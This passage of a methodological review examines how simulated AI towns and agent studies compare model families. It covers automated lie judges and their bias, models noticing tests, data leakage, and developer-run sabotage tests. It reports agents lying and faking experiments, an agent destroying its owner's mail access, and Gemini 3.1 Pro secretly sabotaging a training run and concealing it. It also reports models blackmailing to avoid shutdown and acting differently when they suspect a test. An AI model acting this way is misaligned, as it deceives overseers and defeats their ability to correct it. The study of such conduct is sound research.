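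The discrepancy affects one of the study's conclusions, that Gemini agents behaved slightly better in the mixed town than in their own. Their violation rate of 4.2 per cent in the mixed town matches the breakdown. If they committed about half of the missing 115 crimes, the improvement disappears, and if they committed more, they behaved worse in the mixed town. This is quite possible, since they committed 92 per cent of the crimes in the breakdown.

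### No crimes, eighteen lies

The Claude town had the fewest crimes of the five towns but the most confirmed lies, with 18. Begging for credits under false pretences isn't a crime in this town, so the crime count doesn't include it.

Lies are harder to count than physical attacks because they occur in ordinary speech. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an automated judge. It read all 70,489 logged actions, 50 at a time, and flagged 81 as deception. They then audited every flag against the town's records, including the credit ledger, votes and action log.

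| Town | Flags | Confirmed lies | Declared experiments | Wrong flags | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **81** | **39** | **11** | **14** | **17** |

The declared experiments were messages in which Claude agents coordinated to spread false claims and see how other agents would react. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether to count these messages as violations.

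Of the 64 flags that the researchers could check, 14 (22 per cent) were wrong. There were no errors among the 29 flags in the Claude town and four among the eight in the Grok town. In some cases, the judge treated a true accusation as a lie. One Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The judge labelled the complaint fabricated, but the records confirmed both crimes. Towns with more crime have more true accusations for a judge to misclassify, so this kind of error makes them look dishonest as well.

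The Claude and mixed towns were almost tied on raw flags, at 29 and 28, but the audit confirmed 18 lies in the Claude town and 12 in the mixed town. The Claude town's lead is still fragile, because its agents mostly lied about their balances, which can be checked against a ledger, whereas boasts such as "I rewrote the ledger" cannot be checked. If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed town were lies, its total would rise to 21, above the Claude town's 18. The totals also depend on how long each town ran. The Claude town's 18 lies in 15 days amount to 1.2 a day, while the Grok town's four lies in about four days amount to one a day. The lies also came in clusters, because a false plea to five agents counts as five lies. All 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes.

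Since the researchers audited only the flagged actions, they don't know how many lies the judge missed. The judge saw at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and when a request to it failed, the software recorded all 50 actions in the batch as innocent. Even if a person read a random sample of 300 unflagged actions and found no lies, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, or about 700 lies in the whole log. A better method for lies about credits is to use a program, rather than an AI judge, to find every message in which an agent states its balance and compare the stated balance with the ledger.

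### Judges from the same family

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came from the same family as the model behind the agents in one town, Gemini 3 Flash. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the judge to miss lies in that town. Suppose, for example, that Alder and Birch agents each lie in 20 of 1,000 messages and that the judge is a Birch model. If it detects 16 of Alder's lies but only ten of Birch's, and wrongly flags ten honest messages from each, it reports 26 lies for Alder and 20 for Birch, although both lied equally often.

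*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the same judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 3,000 replies to users in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. On a five-point scale, it scored replies from its own family 0.99 points higher than the GPT and Claude judges did. Much of that gap is general leniency, since the published averages imply that it also scored other developers' replies about 0.56 points higher, which leaves roughly 0.4 points for favouritism. It flagged failures in 9.7 per cent of the crisis replies, compared with 30.8 per cent for the Claude judge. The study compared the judges with only one psychologist, and Keeman and Keeman were developing a judge of their own, but the result is a good reason not to rely on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

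A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so a measure of favouritism has to account for quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of older open-weight models judge pairs of answers. A simple comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others put Qwen's bias at 16 percentage points and Yi's at about zero. But Qwen models wrote the best answers and Yi models the worst. When Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge, both families showed a bias of 7.6 points, and all four fell between 3.4 and 8.4. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity, since judges favoured text they could predict more easily.

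Current models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed it. This happened even though the models' names were hidden, and revealing them slightly reduced the bias. The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how one measures it. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower out of five. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear which rankings were right.

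Automated judges can favour their own answers even when they give yes-or-no verdicts, as a lie detector does. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a comma. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. A panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no visible favouritism between a GPT and a Claude model that graded with a detailed rubric. This suggests the effect isn't universal, although the test had only one model per family.

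The benchmark by Li and colleagues is closest to the situation in the towns, because its judges looked for misconduct in the records of agents' actions. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found misconduct in their own runs 2.5 to 5 percentage points less often than the other judges did, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed no difference. Removing each model's verdicts on itself changed six of 318 results and none of the rankings. The models' misconduct rates ranged from 0 to 63 per cent, so a bias of a few points could hardly change the overall order, although it could easily swap two models that are three points apart.

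For Emergence World, the effect of a biased judge depends on the finding. Gemini agents told ten of the 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town. A judge that favoured Gemini would have missed some of those, so favouritism can't explain the result. The gap between 18 lies in the Claude town and five in the Gemini town is more doubtful, because the judge may have missed some of Gemini's. Running a judge from a fifth developer over the same logs would be an easy check, although that judge would have its own biases. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which compared AI judges with human labels on human-rights questions, the Grok and Gemini judges missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while the ChatGPT judge did the reverse.

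### Deciding what to count before the first run

Akkil and colleagues report eleven indicators, and no town did best on all of them. The mixed town had the most public posts, the widest use of tools, the most varied relationships and the busiest economy. A writer could cite those four to call it the liveliest society in the study, although seven of its ten residents died. The researchers deserve credit for publishing every indicator and warning against ranking the towns by any single one. But they didn't name a main indicator, so the blog post and press coverage could lead with crime.

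Before the first run, the investigator should write down one main outcome in enough detail that two people would count it the same way. For a simulated town, it could be "successful punches, thefts and fires per agent-day during the first three days". The investigator should also decide in advance how to treat failed attempts and what happens to the count when an agent dies. All other measurements are secondary, but the report should include every one, especially results that conflict with the main one.

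Li and colleagues did part of this. They named the rate of misconduct as their primary measure and severity as their secondary, but they acknowledge that they chose which pairs of models to compare after seeing the results. Awuni and colleagues went further by setting two things before the analysis. They reserved 66 of their 200 prompts to confirm what they found in the rest, and they fixed the rules for excluding a model or a human rater.

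The plan should include the exact instructions for an automated judge. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient wording of the rules changed between 32 and 70 per cent of the verdicts of four AI judges, almost always from unsafe to safe. The judges were following the new wording, so an investigator who edits the instructions after seeing the counts can shift the total towards a preferred result.

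To test the judge, two people who don't know which model produced each action should independently label a sample of flagged and unflagged actions. The sample should include every condition, because the audit found that a judge can be perfect in one town and wrong half the time in another. The investigator can then report, for each model, how often the judge missed the behaviour and how often it raised a false alarm.

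Agreement among AI judges does not replace checking their verdicts by hand, because the judges can all make the same mistake. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, at least three of the four judges agreed on 96.5 per cent of the runs, but nobody checked the verdicts by hand. In the tests by Keeman and Keeman, three judges appeared to agree closely about the tone of replies, mainly because they gave nearly every reply a 4 or a 5.

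Human raters disagree too. The two raters whom Awuni and colleagues kept gave the same label to only 266 of 400 pairs of answers. When raters disagree, or when no record exists to check a claim against, the investigator can calculate the result twice, once counting the doubtful cases as violations and once leaving them out. For the lies in Emergence World, the mixed town comes out ahead of the Claude town when the doubtful cases are counted and behind it when they are left out.

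## Judging whether a simulation tests real behaviour

Two people can agree on how many times one agent used the attack tool on another and still disagree about what that number means. Calling it a measure of aggression assumes construct validity, and expecting the same model to be aggressive when it runs a warehouse assumes external validity. Running the simulation more times doesn't test either assumption. A thousand simulated towns of Grok agents would give a very precise crime rate for such towns, but the agents might still have been playing a part, have noticed that nothing around them was real, or have been repeating a story from their training data.

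### A punch as a move in a game

An agent in a text town can punch only because a designer wrote a punching tool, and it may do so because its role calls for a fight. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues in general against inferring motives from such episodes. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and criticises research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have.

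"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but researchers noted down the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. One of Nim's sequences was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

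Summerfield and colleagues see the same problems in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and descriptions of models as having beliefs and wishes. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

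Their most useful point for a simulated town is that experiments need controls. When told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down, some models keep working, and researchers report that the models resist being switched off. A harmless control would tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. The model would presumably waver there too, and testing both cases would show how much of the first result comes from contradictory instructions. A town could include a similar control by giving one agent the role of rearranging the library every night, which is as odd as an instruction to provoke fights but hurts nobody. If Grok agents rearranged the library more faithfully than Claude agents, part of the gap in violence could come from how literally the two models take a role.

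Agents in real use also act on prompts and roles. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, keeps an agent's personality and instructions in text files and inserts them into the model's input on every turn. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gave OpenClaw agents real email accounts and let researchers try to break them. An agent called Ash agreed to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. She pressed it to delete an email about the secret, but it had no tool for deleting emails. With her approval, it reset its whole email set-up and lost access to its mail, which was a real loss for its owner whatever Ash's motives were.

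This reply works for some claims and not for others. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor who plays a gangster well tells us little about how he behaves at home. But companies deploy agents to play roles, so how a model responds to a role is worth measuring. "Grok agents act on permission to fight more readily than Claude agents" would be a sensible claim to test, and the result would be useful to anyone who writes prompts. "Grok is violent" is a broader claim and would need evidence from roles that don't mention fighting. A model could also reasonably treat hitting a character in a story differently from deleting someone's mail. If it did, its behaviour in the town would be a poor guide to what it does when the damage is real.

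### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias a result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which follows up a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two cases. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would never do to real systems, so the test overestimates the danger. A model may also behave better than usual because it suspects a test of its conduct, in which case the test underestimates the danger. In the paper's simulations, most of the models questioned in a majority of runs whether services such as GitHub were simulated. Every model except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

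The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

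| Developer | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each scored highest among their developer's models. Their scores are within 0.06 of each other, while the scores of Anthropic's models span 0.13. On this evidence, the choice of Claude model in the town affects the score more than the choice of developer. The ranking at the top is also uncertain. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The choice of real conversations could also reorder the models, because every model rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural.

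Recognition also depends heavily on the material. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

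Models that can recognise a test when asked don't always mention it unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, put models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3 per cent of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. Yet the Opus model was slightly better at spotting these tests when asked directly, so a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one. The rate of unprompted mentions also varies by task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) studied how models respond to hints about a preferred answer, and the rate stayed below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The exceptions were Kimi K2.6, Inkling and two Qwen models.

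Developers can't currently be compared fairly on these spontaneous remarks, because some hide their models' reasoning or release only summaries. *Propensity Inference* (2026) therefore limits its analysis to models with consistently readable reasoning. A family whose reasoning is public will seem to suspect a test more often than one whose reasoning is hidden, even if both notice equally often.

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic changed the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to voice this suspicion, the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios that tempt it to. OpenAI also writes on its alignment blog that this awareness has already influenced the results of such tests.

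*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measures how much behaviour differs when a model suspects a test. Six models received eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which following a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm, such as making up a solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and acid. Each task appeared in six forms, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion. This is a correlation, and the tasks that look most like tests may also have the most obvious hazards. Suspicion does not always make a model careful, either. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that the test "probably wants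 the pour done" and mixed the chemicals.

If two families recognise tests at different rates, the difference can pass for one of character. Suppose Alder and Birch agents both take 15 tons of fish when they believe the lake is real and ten when they suspect a test. If Alder suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs and Birch in 30 per cent, the average catches are:

Alder: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5 tons

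Birch: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 15 = 13.5 tons

Alder looks three tons more restrained, though both models would treat a real lake the same way. If suspicion affects both models equally, the false gap is the difference in their recognition rates times the effect of suspicion, here 0.6 × 5 = 3 tons.

By the same formula, the false gap can't be larger than the effect of suspicion, because recognition rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. With DeepSeek's 15-point effect, two models whose recognition rates differed as much as Sonnet 4.5's and Opus 4.5's rates of spontaneous remarks about being tested would seem about three points apart in safety. DeepSeek's own rate of unsafe actions rose from 2 per cent in chat to 80 per cent with the robot arm, and suspicion of a test could account for at most 15 of those 78 points. The estimate is rough, because a model may recognise a test without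 mentioning it, which would make the 15-point figure less accurate. Even so, evaluation awareness explains small differences between models much better than very large ones.

More realistic surroundings make a simulation harder to tell from real use, but only up to a point. Souly and colleagues adapted Petri, Anthropic's tool for having one model stage scenarios for another, so that the surroundings resembled Claude Code, a coding agent. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell the result from real use, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. Scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research still looked like tests. That isn't always a flaw, since a model might also suspect a test if it received such a strange request in real use. This defence doesn't apply to a simulated town, because nobody employs agents to live in one.

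An easy check would be to tell the agents in half of the runs that the lake is a simulation and say nothing in the rest. If Alder's catch changes and Birch's doesn't, their ranking depends partly on what they believe about the lake. The investigator could also ask a copy of each agent whether it thought the lake was real, but only after the run, because asking earlier would suggest to the agent that it might not be.

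### Games the models have read about

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, including reports of the experiments that researchers now run on them. A custom that develops in a group of agents may come from their interactions or may reproduce published findings about how groups behave.

The dispute over whether simulations test real behaviour began with the naming game, a word-matching game that Flint and colleagues later used to study group size. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents choose from a list of names. The groups settled on a common name, although the agents didn't know they belonged to a group. The groups also tended to favour certain names even when individual agents had shown no preference, and a small minority that stuck to a different name could overturn the group's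 choice.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The first is that the software reduces an agent's list to the matching name after each success, so later agreement on that name is almost built in. The second, more far-reaching objection is *data leakage*, meaning that the test material, or a description of it, was in the training data. A model that recognises the game may simply copy how players behave in that material. The title's "observationally equivalent" means that emergent behaviour and data leakage would produce the same record of play, so the record can't be used to tell them apart.

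To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave fourteen models the rules, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, since the structure of the game would still be recognisable. They would find a completely new game more convincing, but someone would first have to invent one worth studying.

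Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models recognised a different game. Several models were asked whether they were playing with one partner or a population, and all of them answered one partner. With two players, the best plan is to keep the first name that works. In a group, agents that did this would fail to agree, because different pairs would keep different names. The groups did reach agreement, so the agents can't have been rigidly following the plan they described. The same argument applies to the point about the software, since agreement within a pair can get in the way of agreement across the group.

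They add that nothing in the literature specifies which name should win, and that a player following a remembered script would not abandon an established name because a minority refused to use it. In some Llama 3.1 70B groups, the agents even switched from a name they were all using to another without any organised minority.

The spontaneous switch is the strongest of these points, because it is hard to see which published result the agents could have been reproducing. Differences in behaviour between models are weaker evidence, since the models may have been trained on different text. Both sides also rely on models' answers to questions, which may have little to do with how the models play.

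Bin Tareaf tested twelve small open-weight models and found that whether a model could name an experiment did not predict its behaviour in it. A better test changes the game so that the remembered answer is no longer a good one. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, so a player who wants the most points should reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B instead rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people use in the ordinary game. That looks like memory, but the same model had shown no clear cutoff in the ordinary game, where a remembered rule should have appeared first.

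The naming game gave a mixed result. In five models, agents agreed from the first round, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the groups still settled on the same name, but they needed 75 to 129 rounds to reach a stable convention instead of 50. The list order had provided a shortcut, and the models also shared a bias towards that name. The agents also did some real adjusting to each other, which the original set-up had hidden.

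Leakage matters less to someone choosing an agent than to someone studying people. A buyer doesn't mind if Alder shares water fairly because it was trained on text about shared resources, as long as it also does so in jobs unlike the textbook case. The comparison may be unfair, though, if only one family was trained on text about the test. GovSim's fishery has been public since 2024, so a new model may have learned the sustainable catch of ten tons each from its training data. The investigator can check for this by letting the remaining stock grow by half each month instead of doubling. The sustainable catch is then about 6.7 tons each, and a group that still takes ten tons each will empty the lake in the third month. Asking the models a few questions about the new rule beforehand would rule out bad arithmetic as the cause.

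### Checking a simulation against records

The most direct test of a simulation is to compare it with records of what it imitates. Tomašević and colleagues did this with a simulation of a technology forum on Voat, a discussion site similar to Reddit. Real activity varies from month to month, so they compared their 30 simulated months with 30 separate months of real records.

They used ten real samples to set the simulation's population, turnover and level of activity, and compared the results with a different set of 30. The numbers of users, new threads and daily active users roughly matched. That test is fairly easy to pass, because the researchers had set the rates behind these numbers from the same forum. Features that they hadn't set so directly are more informative, and the simulation matched those less well. The simulated users wrote too many comments, rarely spoke to the same person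 twice, and formed a larger and looser core of regulars than the real users did.

The simulation's opening posts were also much more toxic than real ones, while its comments were less toxic. An investigator who looked only at the average would find the simulated forum too toxic and might tone down all the agents, which would make the comments even less realistic. Validation should therefore compare several aspects of behaviour, including some not used to tune the model.

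The comparison with people should also cover how behaviour changes over time. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, eight of eleven models began a game by contributing about as much to a common pool as people do. By the last round, none was close to the human level. Bin Tareaf had fixed in advance how large a difference would still count as a match. This is stricter than the Voat study's test of whether the uncertainty ranges of the simulated and real figures overlapped, because ranges can overlap simply by being wide.

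Both of these comparisons are with people, but for a claim about Alder and Birch, the investigator would need records of Alder and Birch agents at work. Companies that run agents do keep records, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that measures such as clicks, user retention and completed tasks show whether a system serves the company that deployed it. These measures don't test a benchmark's claims about the model's conduct.

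### Whether a ranking holds in deployment

No published study appears to have checked a social simulation's ranking of model families against agents in real use. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI and concerns ordinary chat.

Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have a new model write it instead. An automated judge counts kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and these counts serve as a forecast. After the new model's release, the same judge examines its real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the real figures. When a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts were usually right about the direction. Across all 20 kinds, though, they were on average no more accurate than assuming no change. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

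Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a method that outsiders could copy. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by these replies and again by their real traffic. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report that the WildChat replies correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

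A ranking from realistic chat data gives some information about deployment, but it gets roughly one pair in three wrong. The test was easy in some ways, because it used real users' messages and the same kind of judge scored both sides. For misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool use, the forecasting errors were about 37 times larger. All five models came from OpenAI, so the study can't show whether a ranking of model families would hold in deployment.

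Sheahan and Carroll did compare developers in a separate test, which covered 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had Petri scores, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday conversations, while Petri's scenarios involve high-stakes temptations. But neither ranking comes from deployment. The two tests could agree because both predict real conduct, or because both measure a general quality such as how well a model follows instructions. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is correct.

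Rankings can also change sharply between settings that present the same task. In Alt's experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was safer in chat than Claude Fable 5.2, with 2 per cent unsafe actions against at least 11 per cent. With the robot arm, DeepSeek's rate was 80 per cent, while Claude's was at most 31 per cent in every setting. Both models had the information that revealed the hazard each time. The arm was simulated, so this isn't evidence from deployment either. But if a ranking can reverse between two versions of one task, it is risky to assume it will carry over from a fishery to a company's budget.

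A direct test would rank several models in the fishery, assign the same models at random to comparable real jobs with a shared resource, such as a common allowance of computing time, and compare the two rankings. Comparing only two families in one job would prove little, because a worthless simulation would still rank the better one first half the time. The chance that such a simulation would match the full order falls to one in six with three models and one in 24 with four.

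### Agents in the wild

Some people have looked for family differences by watching agents that already have real tools and contacts. *Agents of Chaos* seems to offer such a comparison, with four agents running on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and many tried to trick them. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which agents obeyed strangers, revealed private information or reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished.

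The four Kimi agents were all on one owner's server, and both Claude agents were on another's. If the Kimi agents failed more often, the cause could be the model, the permissions and instructions their owner had set up, or the number of agents on the server, since mistakes have more chances to spread among four agents than between two. The data can't separate these explanations, so counting each model's failures wouldn't show which model is better. For a comparison of models, the study has only one server per model, however many messages the agents sent.

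The agents also had different tasks and attackers. The volunteers chose which agents to approach and what to try. An agent that several people attacked for days had more chances to fail than one they left alone, and an agent with a reputation for falling for tricks probably attracted more attacks. Counting failures per attack would help only if the attacks were equally difficult.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen with real tools, and they don't present their study as a comparison of models. Their deployed agents differed from the residents of a simulated town in that people started most of the agents' actions. The agents could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and they kept asking their owners for instructions. A tendency that appears in a simulated town after days without human contact may seldom develop in agents like these.

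In AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in 2025, agents running on models from several developers each have a computer, share a group chat and work towards common goals, such as raising money for charity. The shared organiser and goal remove some of the confounding in *Agents of Chaos*. But the agents divide up the work, so they don't have the same tasks, and they read each other's messages, so they aren't independent. If one agent writes most of the emails, it will also make most of the mistakes in emails. Observing such a group for a long time is a good way to get ideas about how models differ, but those ideas then need a test in which the models swap jobs.

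Owners could provide better evidence with little effort. OpenClaw lets its user choose the model and keeps the agent's instructions and memory in files, so an owner could run the same agent on Kimi for two weeks and then on Claude for two weeks. With enough owners, half of them starting with each model, differences in the owners' habits and kinds of work would balance out. Each owner would need to restore the original files before switching, because otherwise the second model would inherit the first one's notes, including any promises to strangers.

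## Who runs the test and whether others can repeat it

Companies have some control over nearly every comparison of model families. A developer may write the test and run it on its own models and its rivals'. A firm that sells agents or safety software may own the simulated world used in the test. Each developer also decides what its service provides on a given day, no matter who runs the study. For example, an owner who ran the same agent on Kimi for two weeks and then on Claude for two weeks would still depend on both developers, since either could change its model partway through.

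When a company controls a study, readers need to know what errors that control could have introduced and whether anyone else can check for them. A commercial interest doesn't make a result false. Companies also pay for studies that few universities could afford, and a developer can examine its own models in ways that outsiders can't.

### Developers that test their rivals

Anthropic has published two rounds of work on *agentic misalignment*, its term for an agent that acts on its own motives against its operator's instructions. In 2025, its researchers put models from several developers, including its own, into fictional workplace scenarios, and some of the models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The second round, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), tested models from six developers in new scenarios using Petri, Anthropic's own testing tool.

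In one scenario, the agent is a research assistant at an AI company. The team is about to train away part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent has objected, but the project leader has overruled it. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the training program would load any suitable file left in a certain folder. It put a file of zeros there, so the program ran for three hours and reported success without making the intended change. Gemini left this out of its summary and admitted it only when the project leader asked direct questions.

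Lynch and colleagues then ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. The table gives the number of runs in which each model interfered with the training without permission.

| Developer | Runs with interference, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 2; Opus 4.8: 5; Opus 4.5: 8; Sonnet 4.6: 11; Opus 4.6: 13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 5; GPT-5.5: 7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 8; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19 |
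| xAI | Grok 4.3: 3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4: 8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 11 |

Most of these agents told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid it in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did. With 20 runs per model, the 95 per cent interval for Gemini's rate of secret sabotage is 34 to 74 per cent, and a model with no cases could still have a rate of up to 16 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore differs from the other models in this scenario. But the table does not support a claim about families, because Anthropic's five models range from 2 to 13 and every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro falls within that range.

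The most likely source of bias is the search for scenarios. Lynch and colleagues looked for situations in which models misbehave, and they revised this scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version that would have made it misbehave. Suppose every draft of a scenario has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a serious failure, whichever model it targets. A team that tries 50 drafts on Birch will find a failure 92 per cent of the time, and one that tries five on Alder will find one 23 per cent of the time. Testing every model with the same number of drafts would remove Alder's advantage.

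Uneven searching can't fully explain Gemini's result, because the researchers also developed the scenario on Opus 4.5, which never secretly sabotaged the training. But they may have kept this scenario because Gemini did something remarkable in it. Lynch and colleagues say that the results are not a broad ranking of models.

Anthropic also supplied the standard of conduct. Lynch and colleagues refer to Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, because Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. The choice of standard matters little for the 11 runs with secret sabotage, which hardly anyone would defend. It matters more for open interference, because some developers might want an agent to pause a worrying job and tell the team. By their standard, a high number for open interference in the table would be partly a good sign. The researchers used GPT-5.5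 as the judge instead of an Anthropic model, but this meant GPT-5.5 graded its own runs.

A developer can also train its models on the kind of situation it tests. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the blackmail tests of 2025, so a newer Claude's good score on those tests can no longer be compared fairly with that of a rival whose developer never worked on them. The improvement may not extend to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found that training older Claude models directly on cases like a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A developer that wants to compare its models with others should keep some scenarios hidden from its training teams.

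Few outsiders could pay for a test on this scale, but they can check this one. Petri is open source, and Anthropic has put all 240 transcripts of the sabotage scenario online. An outsider could have another model grade them, or recount the results. At least one small inconsistency needs checking, because Lynch and colleagues write that Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate of interference, with three runs in 20, but they report only two for Opus 4.7. They also list Claude Mythos Preview among the models in their study, but it isn't among the twelve in this count.

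Outsiders can't run every test that a developer can. Only OpenAI could compare forecasts of its models' conduct with its private records of real conversations, and only Anthropic could reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested by changing the model's internal activity. A developer's own report is often the only evidence of this kind available.

### Exchanging models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. A rival has no reason to be lenient, but its tests may still be unfair, because it knows how to prompt and configure its own models and has to guess with someone else's.

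If both developers test both models, a reader can estimate how much each test favours its maker. Suppose Alder's developer finds misconduct in 10 per cent of Alder's runs and 20 per cent of Birch's, while Birch's developer finds it in 18 per cent of Alder's and 12 per cent of Birch's. Let *d* be the number of points by which Birch is really worse, and *h* the number of points by which each test favours its maker's model. Then:

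*d* + *h* = 10

*d* − *h* = −6

Adding the two equations gives *d* = 2 and *h* = 8. Birch is slightly worse, but most of the difference each company reported came from the advantage of writing the test. Either report alone would have left readers confident in a misleading result.

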